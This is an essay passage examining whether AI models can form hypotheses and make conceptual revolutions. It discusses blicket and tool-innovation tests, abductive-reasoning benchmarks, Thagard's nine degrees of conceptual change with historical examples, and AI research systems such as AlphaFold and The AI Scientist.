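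Thagard gave ChatGPT a disguised version of the puzzle, with the blickets renamed "goobles", so that it couldn't look up the answer. ChatGPT solved the puzzle and explained its reasoning in terms of hypotheses about what might set off the machine. According to ChatGPT, it had not used Bayesian probabilities because it didn't have the relevant ones, and Thagard suspects the same is true of children. He attributes the earlier failure to LaMDA, the Google model that Gopnik's group had tested, and reports that its successor, Gemini, handles the puzzle as children do.

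Changing the word was less of a safeguard than it appears, because the structure of the puzzle stays the same. A model that has absorbed many accounts of the experiment may have learned that the machine matters and the colour doesn't. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), by Eliza Kosoy, Gopnik and others, reports that LaMDA cited published papers in pilot runs, so the researchers had already replaced "blicket" with "Zerpda" and changed the objects and colours. LaMDA still did badly despite having plenty of access to this literature, so exposure alone doesn't guarantee success. The gooble result is good evidence that the later model was better at this kind of problem.

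*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) contains a harder version. A dotted machine lights up for a single object of the right kind. A striped one stays dark with only a blue pyramid or only an orange sphere on it, but lights up with both. A new machine might follow either pattern, so the solver must form hypotheses about both how it works and which objects matter. This is closer to science, where part of the problem is often finding out what sort of cause to look for.

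Gopnik also makes a wider argument that does not depend on blickets. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) define imitation as generalising within what people already know, and innovation as going beyond it. They regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing or print. In their view, the models are very good at passing on knowledge but are not trained to find out the truth. They also tested this with tools. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round bottom to trace.

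The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several models. In one part they asked which object went best with the usual tool, and in the other which object could do the tool's job.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
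| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Yiu and colleagues conclude that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for innovation with tools. All the models they tested did worse than small children on the second question, which supports their conclusion for those models. But their results also support Thagard's view that such failures soon go out of date. Guessing among the three options would score about 33%. Text-davinci-003 scored far below that, so it systematically favored the wrong object, while GPT-4, from the same company, chose the right one three times out of four. Both models learned from text, so a fixed barrier to innovation would be unlikely to produce such a large difference between them.

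Thagard replied to the blicket study but not to the tool study. That is a pity, because the tool study includes a comparison with humans, which his own tests lack.

### Testing the tests

Thagard wrote the questions and judged the answers himself. He is a philosopher who has studied explanation for fifty years, so he is well qualified to judge, but someone else might find the same answers glib. For the apple question, he compared ChatGPT with one engineer. A study with several judges who didn't know which answers came from people would give a better idea of how good ChatGPT's hypotheses were.

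One advantage of his informal method, however, is that a human judge can give credit for an unexpected idea, though the verdict then depends on that judge's taste. Many benchmarks mark an answer right only if it matches the one explanation the testers preferred. *GEAR* (2025) objects that "best" may mean simplest in one case and most novel in another, and that false hypotheses can still be useful because they suggest experiments. Marking particle theories of sound as simply wrong would miss part of their value.

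The larger studies of 2026 have not solved this problem. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey that also ran several models on standard tests, concludes that most tests are static, cover narrow domains, and do too little to separate forming a hypothesis from selecting one. This matters for Thagard's claim because a model that picks the right answer from a list has shown only that it can select a hypothesis. *AbductionBench* (2026) refers to tests that use clinical case reports and battery research, so the range of subjects is growing.

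*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) treats the two abilities as separate tasks and trains models on both. The training rewards correct answers, covering the evidence, and getting the direction of explanation right, so that the hypothesis explains the facts and not the reverse. Covering the evidence is much the same strength that makes the oxygen theory win over the phlogiston theory in ECHO. The project also tests the trained models on unseen data, because an improvement on one benchmark may reflect only its subject or format.

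*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compares AI with human scientists. Its main finding, stated in the title, counts against any simple ranking of either above the other. One of its scoring sheets has a 1 to 10 rating for each explanation's clarity, causal reasoning, theoretical depth, creativity and persuasiveness. These are sensible criteria for a new theory, but the sheet has no score for whether the theory's predictions come true, so a false theory could do well on all of them.

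The biggest weakness in Thagard's evidence on theory choice is probably that the disputes are familiar. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models, like people, tend to reject valid deductions whose conclusions contradict common beliefs, and tests whether a similar bias affects abduction. Such a bias would help a model on most famous scientific disputes, because the best theory is now also the common belief. For example, a model could choose oxygen without considering the weight of metals.

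One remedy would be to change the facts. Testers could describe a world in which metals get lighter when they burn, and say that only phlogiston explains this. In the small network above, the two theories would swap values, with phlogiston at 0.52 and oxygen at −0.15. A model that still chose oxygen would be relying on what it had read about our world. If it chose phlogiston, and also followed the invented facts in many other cases, that would be much better evidence that it can judge explanations than another correct answer about Lavoisier.

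## Conceptual revolutions and whether a machine has made one

Chemists who gave up phlogiston for oxygen also had to reclassify much of chemistry. They had thought a metal was a compound of phlogiston and a powder called calx, but they now decided that the metal was a simple substance and the calx was the compound. Thagard's *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992) is about changes of this sort. According to Gonzalez (2011), in a later collection with the same title, the book's seven main cases run from Copernicus to plate tectonics.

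### Kinds, parts and nine degrees of change

Thagard pictures a conceptual system as a network with several sorts of link. The links record, for example, that a canary is a kind of bird, that a beak is part of a bird, that canaries are yellow, and that Tweety is a canary. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, built a formal model of the theory in which kind links and part links specify what the world contains. Both sorts of link form trees, so a canary is a bird and therefore an animal, but it can't also be a fish.

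Thagard lists nine kinds of conceptual change, roughly in order of severity:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Adding an instance | That blob in the distance is a whale |
| Adding a weak rule | Whales live in the Arctic Ocean |
| Adding a strong rule, which often helps in solving problems and explaining things | Whales eat sardines |
| Adding a part | Whales have spleens |
| Adding a kind | A dolphin is a kind of whale |
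| Adding a concept | "Narwhal" or "sound wave" |
| Collapsing a distinction between kinds | Darwin's treatment of species and varieties |
| Branch jumping: moving a concept to another branch | The Earth becomes a planet |
| Tree switching: changing the principle behind the whole tree | Biologists classify species by descent |

On this scale, the concept of a sound wave, which Thagard's program PI put together, is a middling change. But a change can be important without being severe. *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)*, a page from the International Society for the Systems Sciences, quotes him giving molecules, atoms and subatomic particles as examples of new parts, and these are among the most important discoveries.

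Thagard (1990) had already argued, using the history of the concept of an acid, that conceptual change is more than a change of belief. Learning that whales eat sardines adds one belief and can leave the others unchanged. But someone who thought whales were fish and learns that they are mammals has to reclassify them, and then has different expectations about their blood, breathing and young.

### Copernicus and Darwin

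In Ptolemy's astronomy the Sun was a planet and the Earth was not. A passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019) attributes this to his definition of a planet as something that orbits the Earth. For Copernicus, on this account, planets orbit stars and the Sun is a star, so the Earth is a planet. The Earth jumped to the branch that already held Mars and Jupiter. The Moon had to leave that branch because it still orbited the Earth, and astronomers eventually made a new category for it and the moons of other planets.

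Darwin made a branch jump too, when he put humans among the animals, but he also changed what the branches stood for. Earlier naturalists had grouped species by physical similarity, and after Darwin the tree represented common ancestry. Much of the old classification survived, because relatives tend to look alike. Where similarity and ancestry suggest different groupings, biologists who classify by descent follow ancestry. They place crocodiles nearer to birds than to lizards, for example, because crocodiles are more closely related to birds, even though they look more like lizards.

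Medicine switched trees in the nineteenth century, when it changed the principle by which it classified diseases. The Hippocratic writers had grouped diseases mainly by their symptoms and the part of the body they affected. After the work of Pasteur, Lister and Koch, doctors grouped infections by the microbe that caused them. They also found that phthisis, a wasting disease of the lungs, and scrofula, a swelling of the neck, were both tuberculosis, and tuberculosis moved to the branch of infectious diseases. The new principle later helped doctors treat infections, because they could choose an antibiotic based on the bacterium.

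Some branch jumps are much smaller. In Gonzalez's collection, Brendan Clarke gives the example of cancer, which doctors before about 1960 generally regarded as degenerative rather than infectious. Researchers then found that viruses cause Burkitt's lymphoma and cervical cancer, and tentatively reclassified some cancers. A machine could make a jump of that size without making a discovery on the scale of Copernicus's.

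### Whether revolutions are rational

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made many philosophers doubt that conceptual revolutions are fully rational. Kuhn compared a scientist's change of allegiance to a conversion, and he called rival systems incommensurable, meaning roughly that they have no common measure. If Ptolemy and Copernicus mean different things by "planet", it is hard to see how evidence about planets could decide between them.

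Thagard agrees with Kuhn that science has had revolutions, but thinks enough carries over from one system to the next for people to compare them. The comparison depends on explanatory coherence. For example, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards against the stars. Ptolemy explained this by giving Mars a second, smaller circle, and did the same for the other planets that behave this way. In Copernicus's system, the single hypothesis that the Earth also moves explains all the backward motions, because the Earth and the other planets overtake one another. An astronomer could see this advantage before deciding what "planet" should mean.

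Thagard also argues that some revolutions break more sharply with the past than others. Scientists may absorb the old theory whole into the new one, keep its successes while reorganising its concepts, reject it, or ignore it. Copernicus's theory supplanted Ptolemy's, while relativity and quantum theory kept much more of Newton's.

This reply needs an objective notion of explanation, as Gonzalez says Thagard recognises, and Kuhn's defenders can challenge him on this point. Newton's gravity acted across empty space with no mechanism, and followers of Descartes thought that this explained nothing. People who disagree about what counts as an explanation will put different links into a program like ECHO, and may get different winning theories. I think Thagard's reply works better for the outcome of a revolution, when the evidence has accumulated, than for the choices individual scientists make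 in the middle of one.

*The Cognitive Science of Science* (2012) extends the theory to the concepts of life, mind and disease. People first explained each of these by gods or souls, then by special qualities, and finally by mechanisms. Thagard concludes that concepts of complex relations tend to replace concepts of simple properties, and that concepts change because theories do. He adds that the change is often emotional as well as intellectual, which partly agrees with Kuhn's description of it as a conversion. But an emotional change can still be reasonable, since people can be excited by a theory because it explains so much.

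### What a machine would have to do

Computers have already played a part in conceptual changes, but only as things for people to think about. In a chapter of Gonzalez's collection, Thagard describes how psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s used an analogy with computer programs to reclassify mental states as states of information processing. Philosophers have usually treated knowledge as a relation between a person and a sentence-like proposition, but in the 2026 draft Thagard argues that the concept should change to include machines as knowers.

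Part of the work a machine would have to do to make a conceptual change is mechanical. Thagard had claimed that the usual formal systems for revising beliefs could handle only the mildest changes, such as new instances and rules. Bozdag and De Benedetto responded with a procedure that revises the conceptual structure directly. It adds the new links, fills in whatever follows from them, and then keeps only parts that fit together. Suppose the old structure lists the Sun as a planet, and someone adds that it is a star, on a separate branch. The model doesn't allow one object to be on two separate branches, so the procedure must remove one of the links. The procedure covers eight of Thagard's nine degrees of conceptual change. The exception is tree switching, which changes how people interpret the tree and not just its structure.

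But a person still has to supply the new link, as Copernicus did when he thought of the Earth as a planet and showed what this would explain. To make a conceptual revolution, a machine would have to propose a reclassification that nobody had given it, together with a theory that made the new arrangement explain more than the old one. An unusual classification is not enough. A chatbot can sort animals by the pitch of their voices, but biologists would not adopt that classification.

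A conceptual revolution also requires the new system to replace the old one, which takes time. Copernicus published in 1543, and most astronomers took at least several more decades to accept his system. A machine could therefore have proposed something revolutionary this year without anyone being able to tell.

Machines may have one advantage in making conceptual revolutions. Thagard points out that computers have no emotional motives, so they are immune to the human habit of believing what suits one's goals. A model has no career that depends on the old theory, for example. But it learns its concepts from what people have written, and Thagard suspects that training lets the majority of documents outweigh the few that disagree. If he is right, a model trained in 1543, when Copernicus published his Sun-centred theory, would have favoured Ptolemy's Earth-centred one.

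### Machines that do research

Thagard writes that an AI model can already do AI research by generating hypotheses and testing them in computational experiments. His notes identify the system as The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and he defers his evaluation of it to the chapter on scientific thinking. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), the system handles the whole process from the first idea to the finished paper. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, and *Nature* published the research on the system in March 2026. The system has real autonomy, since it generated both the hypothesis and the test, but a paper can pass workshop review without changing any concepts.

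Thagard asks how long it will be before the world's best scientists are computer models. He gives no date, and says the answer depends on the nature of intelligence as well as knowledge. He thinks connecting models to robots is already making up for their lack of contact with the world, and he would not be surprised if models soon surpassed "almost all of us in scientific reasoning". He has used ChatGPT and Grok in his own research on musical consciousness and the mind-body problem. He doesn't name them as co-authors, but he expects later models to be full collaborators, and eventually to collaborate with each other.

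Thagard does not apply his degrees of conceptual change to AI in the draft, so the gradings that follow are not his.

*Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, an essay by Krenn and Champion (2026) in *Daedalus*, mentions a 2025 advance in the study of neutron stars, the very dense remnants of exploded stars. When two of them spiral together, they send out gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space. AI algorithms can now use these waves to predict where in the sky the stars will merge, which could give astronomers time to point their telescopes. People set the problem and already had the concepts of neutron star, merger and gravitational wave. Each merger located this way is a new instance, the mildest change on the scale, although observing one could matter more to astronomers than a new taxonomy.

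The same is true of a more famous success, AlphaFold, made by DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had long wanted a way to predict that shape. AlphaFold does this so well that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In Thagard's terms, biologists have learned a great deal about particular proteins, but their concept of a protein has not changed.

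Neither achievement, as described, moves an established concept to another branch or changes the basis of a classification. Problems that people set are unlikely to reveal such changes, because they must first be stated in existing concepts, but a solution can still contain a new way of thinking. Mathematicians had long asked which equations they could solve with formulas built from roots. Around 1830, Évariste Galois answered by classifying equations according to the symmetries among their solutions, which transformed algebra. His main paper did not appear until 1846, fourteen years after his death, so the first reports of a result may not show how far it will change people's concepts.

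A machine that chose its own problems might have a better chance, but it would need a way to tell which were worth choosing. In Mario Krenn's SciMuse project, more than a hundred research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society rated more than 4,000 research ideas generated by AI. Krenn and Champion say they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

### Discoveries that nobody understands

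A machine can also find something new without anyone forming the concept that would explain it. Krenn and Champion describe an AI system that Krenn and two physicists used to design gravitational-wave detectors, in work published in 2025. Hundreds of researchers have worked on designing these detectors over two or three decades. People set the goal, and the system found more than a dozen designs that should in theory be more sensitive. The designs are new instances of a familiar kind. The physicists could confirm the predicted improvement by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still did not understand the general idea behind the designs.

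An earlier case went better. In 2017 Krenn's group worked out how one computer-designed experiment produced entanglement, a quantum link between particles, and found a new, general way to create it. The physicists drew the concept from an example the program supplied, which looks like a conceptual change shared between a machine and people, at about the middle of Thagard's scale. Champion goes further, arguing that current algorithms already achieve several strong kinds of novelty and may be changing scientific concepts.

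Krenn and Champion think that autonomous science is a philosophical problem as well as a technical one. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment, and say that scientists would still want to know how it did so. They take their account of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. This is awkward to apply to a computer, which calculates easily, so Krenn and Champion propose to judge a machine by whether it can teach. If an AI could explain its detector designs well enough for physicists to apply the same idea to a new instrument, that would be good evidence that it had a concept and not just a list of designs.
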